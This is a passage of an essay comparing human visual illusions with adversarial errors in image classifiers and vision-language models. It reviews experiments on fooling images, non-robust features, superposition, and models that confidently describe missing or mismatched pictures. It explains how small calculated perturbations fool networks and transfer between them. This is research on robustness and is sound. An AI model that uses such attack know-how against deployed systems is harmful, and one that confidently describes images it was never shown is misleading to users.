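All six denoising networks had a layer where the patches produced clearly different activity, and the effect was weaker in the classifiers. The most useful comparison is between DiT-XL/2, an image generator, and ViT-B/16, a classifier with a similar design. On a scale where 0.5 is medium, the effect was 0.71 in the generator and 0.29 in the classifier. Ranka and Chopra conclude that training to remove noise matters more than network design. But one untrained copy of DiT-XL/2, with random numbers in place of learned ones, reached 0.74, so training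 cannot be the whole explanation. Untrained copies typically reached 0.36.

A more basic problem with reading these differences as illusions is that the two patches have different surroundings, and nearly any network that combines information from neighbouring parts of a picture will respond to them differently. The difference is interesting if it follows human perception in detail. For a simple grey illusion, activity in one of the generators correlated at 0.78 with the predictions of an established model of human brightness perception. For the 35 colour illusions the correlation was about zero, though that model does not cover colour. Activity also rose steadily as the researchers strengthened two illusions of size, but in untrained networks it changed almost as steadily, sometimes in the opposite direction.

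Ranka and Chopra also tested whether the illusion signal had any effect. When they switched off the 140 most relevant channels in one layer, the signal in a later layer fell by 43.8%, compared with 4.7% for random sets of channels. On images they had not used to choose the channels, the typical fall was about half as large. But when they copied the signal into the processing of a picture without the illusion, the output did not measurably change in any of the four generators they tried. They call such signals "perceptual phantoms". A denoising network's task is to reproduce the picture, and an accurate reproduction gives both patches the same colour. A painter copying the checker shadow would also have to mix the same grey for A and B, however different they looked. So the lack of an illusion in the output is not evidence that the network has none, but the internal signal is the only evidence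 that it has one.

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) may contain the best evidence that networks share a human illusion, the Thatcher effect. When the eyes and mouth in a photograph of a face are turned upside down, the face looks grotesque, but people hardly notice anything wrong if the whole altered photograph is then turned upside down.

Fukiage altered 140 faces in this way and had people rate the naturalness of the originals and the altered versions, both upright and upside down. He then tested 25 image and video generators on the same pictures, measuring each one's error at its own task of predicting a picture from a noisy version. A larger error suggests, roughly, that the picture is less like the training pictures. The alteration increased the generators' errors far more for upright faces than for upside-down ones, and it lowered people's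 ratings in the same pattern. Across individual pairs of pictures, the best generator's increase in error correlated at 0.84 with the drop in people's ratings.

A shared blind spot like this is more informative than shared accuracy. When people and a network both recognise a dog, the dog is enough to explain why they agree, but when both react little to the same upside-down mouth, the explanation has to lie in what they have learned, probably because both have seen few upside-down faces. Nobody trained the generators to have this weakness. But the agreement was incomplete. On computer-generated scenes with mismatched shadows, reflections or lighting, the best correlation was 0.64, and people were more sensitive than the generators to small errors in the colour of reflections. The method also depends on carefully chosen pairs of pictures, because removing a shadow altogether could lower a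 generator's error even though it made the scene less natural.

None of these tests asks a model about an illusion in words, which would also test what it had read about illusions.

### Illusions compared with adversarial errors

These results support a different version of parity from the original one. Some networks probably have some human illusions, but that does not make classifying static as a robin one of them. The table compares human and adversarial errors on four points: whether different observers make the same error, whether a sensible expectation explains it, whether it persists once the observer knows about it, and whether people found it without using a program to search for it.

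| Error | Shared across observers | Sensible expectation | Persists once known | Found without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker shadow | By most people | Yes, shadows darken surfaces | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Faces and letters in pure noise | Partly | Yes, if someone has said to expect them | Apparently not | Yes |
| Fooling images | By some networks, much less by people | Only in part | Hard to apply | Rarely |
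| Perturbed images | By many networks, barely by people | Unclear | Hard to apply | No |

Networks share adversarial errors more than one might expect. The ten networks that Dujmović and colleagues tested mostly agreed on a set of fooling images, though the researchers had chosen the images for that reason. Those networks had all learned from the same collection of photographs, much as the people who share the checker shadow illusion have all grown up with shadows. The faces people see in noise may well be less widely shared than the networks' errors. Veerabadran and colleagues found that tiny changes to images have a very small effect on people too, so Yang and colleagues go a little too far in treating sensitivity to such changes as an illusion unique to AI. Whether an error is widely shared is therefore not enough to separate human illusions from adversarial errors.

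Human illusions and network errors differ more clearly in the expectations behind them. AlexNet's training supported one relevant expectation, that every picture shows something on its list of labels. This makes it reasonable to give static some label, and Rieth's students were in a similar position when they had to expect faces half the time. But the expectation does not favour "robin" over "bagel", and it does not justify 99% confidence. Facts about shadows make square B probably a light square, but nothing about robins or photographs of them makes the static probably a robin. Perturbed images are harder to judge. If the altered panda contained a pattern that usually accompanies gibbons in photographs, the network's error would have a sensible basis, even though nobody can see the pattern.

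When people compare networks' errors to illusions, they usually have in mind illusions that persist after the viewer knows the truth. Someone who has measured the greys in the checker shadow still sees square B as lighter, but can say that the squares match. The human errors most like a network's response to a fooling image do not seem to persist in this way. A few of Rieth's students guessed that the main trials contained only noise, and those students never reported a face or letter in them. They may still have had a fleeting impression of one and chosen not to report it.

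A classifier cannot pass or fail this test in the ordinary sense, because it has no way to take in the information that a picture is static. The closest equivalent is retraining. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network on fooling images, it stopped misclassifying those images but could still be fooled by new ones. People, by contrast, still see the checker shadow illusion however many times they have viewed it.

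The last point, whether anyone had to search for the error, is a matter of degree. People noticed the horizon moon and faces in clouds without any program, and Adelson designed his picture without needing thousands of trials on an observer. The robin static took thousands of rounds, and perturbed images require a calculation. But people also select examples when they photograph the one cloud that looks like a face and ignore the rest, and some network errors can be found without a search. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested was highly confident about blurred noise that nobody had selected. Anyone could come across that error, so it is closer to an everyday illusion than the robin static is, but no good expectation explains it.

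### Illusions as errors on unfamiliar input

Some people think illusions and adversarial errors both happen when a visual system gets inputs outside the range it learned from. On this view, an illusion is the biological version of a network's failure on out-of-distribution pictures.

The Thatcher effect fits this view well, since people have little experience of upside-down faces. Shared errors fit too, because observers with a similar history should have similar gaps. The checker shadow illusion fits much less well. Checkerboards, cylinders and shadows are all familiar, and people make the error by applying an expectation that a great deal of evidence supports. A person who had never seen a shadow might judge the two greys correctly. The moon illusion is also hard to explain this way, since the moon near the horizon is a familiar sight.

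If unfamiliarity caused these illusions, they should also fade with exposure, as a network's errors on particular fooling images fade with retraining. The checker shadow does not fade for people who have looked at it hundreds of times. A defender of the unfamiliarity explanation could reply that a few hundred viewings are few compared with a lifetime of seeing real shadows, and that retraining gave the network many more examples. On ImageNet, retraining worked only with a large number of fooling images. The reply is fair, but it implies that the illusion depends on strong and continuing support from familiar scenes.

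Unfamiliarity alone is not enough to produce a confident error; something else has to push the system towards one answer. People who look at an untuned television normally see static, and Inception-v4 had little confidence in any label for ordinary noise. In the checker shadow illusion, the push comes from a regularity that holds almost everywhere but fails in that picture.

One could save the view by redefining an unfamiliar input as any input in which a learned regularity fails, which might cover the inputs behind both adversarial errors and illusions. The comparison would then depend on which regularities a network has learned. A regularity about wings and beaks would support a very different conclusion from one about scattered pixel values.

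## Which features networks use to recognise objects

The network may have labelled the altered panda a gibbon because of a quirk in its arithmetic, or because the alteration added a pattern that is correlated with gibbons in photographs. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations, and recently for a third, based on how networks store what they have learned.

### How tiny changes add up

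Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early explanation that needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the picture's n colour values:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. If m is the average size of a weight, the score rises by

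ε × n × m.

A picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 colour values. If the average weight is 0.001 and each value changes by 0.01, the score for "gibbon" rises by 0.01 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 1.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps on an ordinary screen. But if "gibbon" had been tied with one other label, a rise of 1.5 would take its confidence from 50% to about 82%.

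Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, noise typically moves the score by 0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.004, which is almost 400 times less than the calculated change does. This fits Szegedy and his colleagues' finding that calculated changes fool networks much more easily than random ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if the picture contains much stronger ones. The explanation also covers very simple classifiers, which can be fooled, so the fault does not require a deep or complicated network. The explanation assumes that weights stay about the same size as pictures get larger. If they shrank in proportion, extra pixels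 would not help the attacker.

Real networks are not linear, though a ReLU network is linear within each of its flat-sided regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a photograph and its altered version lie in the same region, as the linear explanation predicts. They did not, and the path between them was more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does show that the network is not exactly linear around a photograph, but small changes might still roughly add up, because a path can cross many boundaries without the slope changing much at any of them.

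In either case, the arithmetic explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why the network has those weights or what they respond to in ordinary pictures.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weights respond to patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that it averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. In a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

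E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

E stands for the average over all labelled pictures. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach with any permitted δ.

If furriness agrees with the label by 0.8 on average and a permitted change can lower this by only 0.1, furriness still scores 0.7 under attack, so it is a robust feature. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might score 0.3 on ordinary pictures, but if a permitted change can lower this by 0.5, the pattern scores −0.2 under attack and points to the wrong label. It is therefore a non-robust feature, even though it helps the network on ordinary pictures.

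Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that small changes to the image can disrupt. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears has no special status for a classifier. If they are right, the altered panda image contains a pattern that would be decent evidence for a gibbon in an unaltered photograph.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

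To test this, the team took photographs and picked a new label for each one. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary trained network chose the new label, then stored the altered photograph under that label. A photograph that anyone would call a dog might therefore enter the training set as a cat. They trained a new network on only these altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

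One version of the experiment assigned the new labels at random, and the other used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a cut-down version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
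| Altered photographs, labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test because a network that learned from the visible animals would link dogs with "cat" and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. Guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 labels would give 10% accuracy, but the new network got 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the right category.

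Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that exploits those features in one network should work on others. The researchers trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The original network's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

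### Whether one network leaked its knowledge to another

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on these experiments. In one of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the alterations were unnecessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, until it got 63.1% of test photographs right. He had it label the 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with the wrong labels it had given them. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs got 49.7% of the test photographs right.

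In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels then read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. Researchers call this transfer of knowledge from one network to another distillation. On his account, the new network in the original experiment partly recovered what the first one had learned from correctly labelled photographs.

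The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). The experiment works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network must be learning to use the same features, since it cannot be copying the old one's internal constants. If those features did not predict the labels of ordinary photographs, a network that learned them would label such photographs badly. The team suggests that Wallace's first network might have labelled green pictures "frog", even when they showed a horse on grass. A new network could learn from those mistakes that green goes with "frog", which would help it recognise real frogs.

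The reply seems right about the main point. Wallace explains how the knowledge reached the second network, but Ilyas and colleagues need to claim only that there was useful knowledge to pass on. The clothing pictures call for some caution about where that knowledge was. The second network could learn about digits from pictures of dresses because they were varied enough to reveal how the digit network responds to many kinds of picture, though nobody would say that a dress contains a faint 8. Similarly, a network's ability to learn about cats from altered pictures of dogs does not prove that each alteration is a faint picture of something cat-like.

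In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a different leak in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Before the attack, the feature is uncorrelated with the random labels. But each attack pushes the feature slightly towards the new label, creating a weak but consistent correlation that a network can learn. Goh estimates that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed rule prevents this leak. A cat relabelled "dog" still scores about 0.9 on the feature, so a network that learned to associate high scores with "dog" would do worse on its test. The lower figures in the last row of the table are therefore the better evidence.

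### Images that make networks disagree

If an alteration works because of a pattern in the world, it should fool other networks that learned from the same photographs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make alterations that would fool one network but not others. At each step, his program changed a picture to make one network more likely to choose the wrong label and ten others more likely to choose the correct one.

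The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made in the standard way. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with a fixed rule that moved every label one place along the list. A network trained on his images labelled 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 75.9% of them the label one place along. It had learned from the visible objects rather than the alterations.

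Some adversarial images exploit a fault in one network and contain nothing that another network can use. The type of attack also affects whether a new network follows the visible object or the hidden pattern. When Nakkiran used standard attacks that limited the change to each colour value, the new network followed the visible object more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When he limited the total change to the picture instead, it followed the hidden pattern more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

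Nakkiran also built a task in which any weakness had to come from training. The pictures were all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule solves this task and still works when the pictures are changed enormously. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every picture when each pixel value was moved by only 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. The same network was robust if he stopped the training early.

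Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They argue that fixing the faults in networks will not eliminate adversarial images as long as networks also rely on fragile patterns that help them classify images correctly. They say they never meant that every adversarial image comes from a useful feature, or that the photographs alone cause the problem.

Nakkiran raises a more serious objection to the definitions. For any robust feature, one can construct another feature that has the same value for every picture in the data but changes abruptly when any of those pictures is altered slightly. This new feature meets the definitions of useful and non-robust, even though nothing in the pictures is fragile. The definitions therefore cannot show whether the fragility comes from the pictures or from how a network processes them. The mislabelling experiment is better evidence than the definitions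 because it shows that a second network can use the alterations.

The usefulness of non-robust features also depends on the task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in missing parts or removing noise. Features that worked well for labelling were of little use to these methods, and the researchers call them shortcuts tied to one way of training. If a pattern helps to choose between ten labels but hardly helps to work out what a picture looks like, it is further from what people mean by recognising an object.

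### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the photographs. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, which discourages it from using such features. For each training photograph x they took another photograph at random and altered it until the network responded to it almost as it did to x. In symbols, they looked for a picture x′ that minimises

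‖g(x′) − g(x)‖,

where g stands for the quantities the network computes just before it scores the labels. Any pattern that the network ignores should be left over from the random photograph, so it no longer has any connection with the label.

They then trained an ordinary network on the new pictures. It was much harder to fool than usual, although nobody had trained it to resist attack, but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Both results fit the idea that non-robust features make networks easy to fool and also help them answer correctly.

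Physically different images that a visual system treats as the same are called metamers, and each altered picture x′ is roughly a metamer of the original x for the network used to produce it. The pictures made with the adversarially trained network showed much the same content as the originals, while those made with an ordinary network tended to look more like the unrelated photographs they had started from. An ordinary network could therefore compute almost the same final values for a picture in which people see a truck as for a photograph of a dog.

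The network's whole final description of the two pictures is nearly the same, and its label follows from that description. This reveals more than a wrong label alone, since two pictures can share a label for quite different reasons. The pictures look different to people, which suggests that the description doesn't capture what people see. Earlier stages of the network may still have represented the pictures differently.

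People have metamers as well. Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* shows two pictures that most people cannot tell apart, one of which a network labels as a tabby cat and the other as a Persian. He argues that some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose a row of grey squares runs from black to white, each so slightly lighter than the last that nobody can tell neighbours apart. Anyone who sorts the row into "dark" and "light" has to separate two squares that look identical. The same is true of any categories connected by a chain of pictures in which each looks identical to the next.

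The argument applies to people as much as to networks, so it gives the parity reply some support, but little in the case of the panda. One could make a chain of pictures leading from a panda to a gibbon, and a sensible dividing line would fall among the odd hybrids in the middle. The network's line instead runs very close to an ordinary photograph of a panda.

### What adversarial training changes

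In adversarial training, a network learns from pictures that an attacker has altered in the most damaging way permitted. Relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse causes errors, so the network learns to use it less.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect exactly for a simple case with two categories, each a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own average. An ordinary classifier gives more weight to a measurement if it varies little within a category. If v is a measurement's true variance, adversarial training leads the classifier to treat it as if the variance were

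v′ = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the size of attack that the training allows for. Take 1/λ as 0.1. For a coarse measurement with a variance of 1, v′ is about 1.19, so its weight hardly changes. For a very precise one with a variance of 0.01, v′ is about 0.137, nearly 14 times the true value, and its weight falls by the same factor.

The classifier therefore stops using small, reliable differences between the categories, which help with ordinary pictures but which an attacker can imitate with the smallest changes. In this simple case, the training also turns the classifier's most sensitive direction towards the line joining the two category averages. Roughly speaking, the smallest change that alters its answer then makes a picture look more like a typical member of the other category. This is probably why adversarially trained networks are much better than ordinary ones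 at producing pictures that change what people report.

A classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training still produces one that is accurate but fragile. On real photographs, making a classifier robust usually reduces its accuracy to some extent.

They also conclude more broadly that adversarial images are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People decide which changes count as small, and they choose the ones they can hardly see. That is fair, but it does not follow that the choice between a visible tail and a faint pattern is arbitrary. A tail is part of the animal and stays with it in a new setting, and nobody has established the same for a pattern known only from its effect on a network.

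### Texture, background and pose

Some of the patterns that networks rely on are easy for people to see. Geirhos and others reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that a stronger bias towards shape made them more accurate and more robust. Texture is the fine pattern on a surface, such as fur or feathers, while shape is the outline and the arrangement of parts. This finding is consistent with the patterned fooling images, in which Nguyen and his co-authors found repeated small elements and little overall structure, and with the orange that a network classified as a "power drill" after someone had changed its surface.

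Relying on texture works well on the training photographs. Feathers nearly always belong to birds there, and a network can detect them in any small patch without working out where the beak is in relation to the wing. The cue fails when someone separates the texture from its usual object. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gilmer's comment on Ilyas and colleagues even demonstrated networks that had learned to classify from only the finest detail in the pictures, which looks meaningless to people.

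Engstrom and others found in 2019 that rotating and shifting pictures was enough to fool standard convolutional networks. This bears directly on understanding, which includes recognising a thing when the view changes, as people usually can. People also do worse with some unusual views, as the Thatcher effect suggests for faces, so the difference is one of degree.

These results come from networks of the late 2010s and count against the claim that those networks recognised objects as people do. They are much weaker evidence about all networks that could learn from photographs, because better training can reduce a particular weakness, as it did with reliance on texture.

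### Features that share the same units

A more recent explanation attributes adversarial errors to how a network represents features internally. Each layer has a limited number of units, which hold intermediate numbers. The layer may represent each feature as a direction, meaning a combination of activity across its units. With two units, two directions can be at right angles, so they do not affect each other. A third direction cannot be at right angles to both, so it interferes with at least one of them. Researchers say that features are in superposition when a layer represents more features than it has units.

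The arrangement works because most features are absent from any one picture. To read how strongly feature j is present, the network measures the layer's activity along that feature's direction vⱼ. It gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where aⱼ is the true amount of feature j. The sum is interference from every other feature i, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between the two directions. In an ordinary picture few features are active and the interference is small. An attacker can raise many features at once. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1, which could look like the full presence of a feature that is absent. This is the same adding-up that Goodfellow and colleagues described, with features in place of pixels.

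Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial images. They trained tiny networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled how many features a network tried to store by changing how often features appeared together. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although one arrangement was unexpectedly robust. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

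Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in a real network, ResNet-18. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more features. In the network's last stage, an ordinary photograph activated about 126 features on average and a strongly attacked one about 351, though a weaker attack had almost no effect there.

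This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Gorton and Lewis cannot change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot say how much of the problem it causes. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail might also be easier to describe only because there is less to describe. More generally, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that sparse autoencoders can do well on several standard tests even when their directions have barely moved from random starting values. They also warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words.

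Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the explanation more precise in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the overlaps between features alone, and a standard program found almost identical attacks. When every category had its own direction, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial images. The explanation also fits how attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another when the training data left the arrangement of features open and each network developed its own, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

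Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a newer design than AlexNet's, on small photographs. An attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in line with the overlaps between those labels. When they forced ten categories through only two units, the overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. So interference explains much less about a network with enough units for its categories, at least in its final layer. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial errors but not necessary. Their transformers were small and trained from scratch, but the tests show that changes of two brightness levels in 255 can still fool a modern design.

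If Ilyas and colleagues are right about the panda error, the alteration added a pattern that goes with gibbons in real photographs, and the network responded to evidence that people miss. If the error instead came from interference between features that share units, the alteration may have contained nothing to do with gibbons. It would have slightly increased the activation of many unrelated features, and the later stages of the network would have processed their combined effect as "gibbon".

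The mislabelling experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from the altered pictures because the attack activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Networks trained on similar photographs may also arrange their features in similar ways, so a pattern of interference could carry over from one network to another. This possibility fits well with Buckner's proposal that some of these patterns are artefacts, produced jointly by the pictures and the network.

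### What a network's success depends on

Ilyas and colleagues have good evidence that networks use features that predict the labels of photographs they have not seen. But whether a feature is predictive depends on the collection of photographs. If most of the frogs in a collection sit on leaves, green predicts "frog" there. This pattern comes from how people photograph frogs, and it would not hold in a collection of frogs on tarmac. A naturalist also uses habitat as a clue, but she knows that the leaf is not part of the frog, and nothing in a classifier's training requires it to separate the two.

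This makes the argument from error harder to state, because its defender cannot treat the panda's new label as a random failure when at least some alterations carry patterns that help with ordinary photographs. These experiments used altered photographs, so they don't show why a network labelled static as a robin. A search for high-scoring static could find useful patterns, interference or the quirks of one network. The 45 static images that scored 99% would be far too few to train a new network and find out which.

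The same results weaken the case for crediting a classifier with understanding because it does well on photographs. Every visible dog in the training set for the fixed rule had the wrong label, yet the network trained on it correctly labelled 43.7% of ordinary photographs. A network can evidently classify many photographs correctly without using the parts of the picture in which people see the object.

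## Vision-language models shown noise, illusions and altered pictures

AlexNet had to choose one of 1,000 labels for the static it classified as a robin, and none of them meant "noise". A vision-language model takes images and text and responds in free text, so its answer can be that a picture is only static. The answer can also describe parts of a picture, express doubt, or state that two lines look different in length but are equal. If such a model still names a robin, the lack of a better option can't explain the error.

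Free-text answers are also harder to interpret. Most of these models build on a language model trained on an enormous amount of writing, including writing about famous illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. A model that reports this may be responding to the lines or repeating what people usually write about the figure. Researchers try to separate these possibilities by changing or removing the picture and checking whether the answer changes.

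### Noise and plain colour

No published test appears to show how the leading models of late 2026 describe the static image classified as a robin or Nguyen's other fooling images. The available evidence comes from noisy photographs, plain patches and older models.

Learning from captions did not get rid of fooling images. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) describes single images that CLIP scored as a good match for many different captions, although people saw nothing in them that matched the captions. But CLIP only scores how well a picture matches a text, so, like AlexNet, it had no output for rejecting a picture.

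Early examples from models that answer in free text are mixed. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, a 2024 comparison of such models, tested a photograph of cats under heavy noise. GPT-4 described two cats and added that the noise hid the details, while Gemini Pro described a person in a hat with closed eyes. In *Know What You do not Know* (2025), GPT-4V correctly named the ear tag on a sheep, gave confused answers as the noise increased, and finally reported multicoloured noise with no clear objects. Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence, but answered only "Lake", with 60% confidence, when the photograph was very blurry. These percentages are part of the written answers, not softmax outputs. The examples show that a model can decline to identify objects in a noisy picture, but they don't show how often this happens.

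Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, ran a larger test on small, older models. They used 400 parts of photographs in which people see a face that is not human, such as an animal or cartoon face. For each part, they also made a version cut into 64 shuffled tiles and a plain patch of its average colour. The models had to choose from "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". The table shows how often two of them chose "human" under three wordings of the question.

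| Model | Wording | Face-like part | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Category names only | 11.0% | 5.8% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | "Human" means "a human face" | 59.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Hint that there may be a face-like pattern | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | Category names only | 8.8% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | "Human" means "a human face" | 51.2% | 59.0% | 100% |
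| Qwen2-VL | Hint that there may be a face-like pattern | 80.5% | 98.8% | 100% |

With the middle wording, both models called about half of the face-like parts human, but only LLaVA-1.5 did so less often when the face was gone. With the hint, both called every plain patch human. Rieth's students also reported more faces when they expected them, but unlike the single-colour patches, their images contained random blobs, some of which resembled eyes or mouths.

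Chen and colleagues also asked the models to describe 20 plain patches briefly, with no categories to choose from. Qwen2-VL described a person every time, in one case "a person standing in a room with a white wall", but LLaVA-1.5 did not. Evidently, a model may fail to describe a plain patch correctly even when it is free to answer "a plain brown square".

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a later model in the same family, Qwen2.5-VL. Its final-layer activity was much the same with a white picture, a noise picture or no picture, but changed considerably with real photographs. If noise has so little effect, the answer must depend mostly on the words of the question. But language cannot be the whole cause, because *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) finds that image networks trained without any text also impose their own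 pattern on pure noise.

### Pictures that nobody supplied

If a model relies mostly on the question, it might describe a picture even when there isn't one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models without any image. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions testers often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

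The team then gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding without the pictures. They kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. On a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 43.8% without them, or 71% of its usual score. This ratio overstates the problem, because the questions have up to five options and guessing alone would get about 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a model that wasn't shown the pictures.

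Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on a collection of questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it did better than both the leading vision-language models and radiologists. The wording of the questions must give away many of the answers, so this is a flaw in the test as much as in the models. The researchers do not claim that models never use images.

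In other studies, models more often acknowledged that a picture was missing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a student's experiment in which popular models invented a diagnosis for an absent medical image 18% of the time. In *JMed48k* (2026), researchers removed the figures from Japanese medical exam questions, and GPT-5 declined to answer 260 of them. When the researchers told it to guess, it got 25% of those right, compared with about 20% expected by chance. So GPT-5 had mostly declined questions it could not answer from the text.

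Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They paired each question with the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of a different kind, or a plain black image. When the picture was wrong or black, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty 76% of the time and GPT-5.4 97%. The paper's own error rates are lower because they are a share of all pairs, including those with the right picture, and so cannot exceed 75%.

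In another condition, the models also had to classify each picture as related to the question, unrelated or blank. Claude Opus 4.8 classified only 15% of the wrong and black pictures as related, and GPT-5.4 classified 24% that way. The two conditions are not perfectly comparable, because in the ordinary condition another model checked only whether an answer expressed uncertainty. The high rates there may therefore include answers that confidently pointed out that the picture was wrong. But the drop is large enough to suggest that these models can often detect when a picture does not fit the question, and that they often answer anyway unless asked to check. BLIP2, the weakest of the 14 models, classified every picture as related even when asked to check.

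Telling a model that it may decline has a similar effect when a question has no correct answer. On one set of such questions in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly declined 1.2% under an ordinary prompt and 41.5% when the prompt allowed it to decline. GPT-5's rate rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, so both models still answered most of the questions.

The likely cause resembles AlexNet's problem with static. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the usual training data contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so training never corrects a model for answering as if it had the right one. After training on such examples, the models stopped describing blank images, but they still accepted some wrong pictures of the right kind and sometimes refused valid ones. Similarly, adding a "none of these" label to classifiers had worked best on inputs like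 the examples added in training.

### Illusions and fake illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an equal circle surrounded by large ones. A model could give the right answer by recognising the figure and recalling that the two central circles are equal, without comparing them. To test for this, researchers can enlarge one of the central circles and leave the surrounding circles unchanged. A model that relies on recall will still call the central circles equal, while one that compares them will report a difference.

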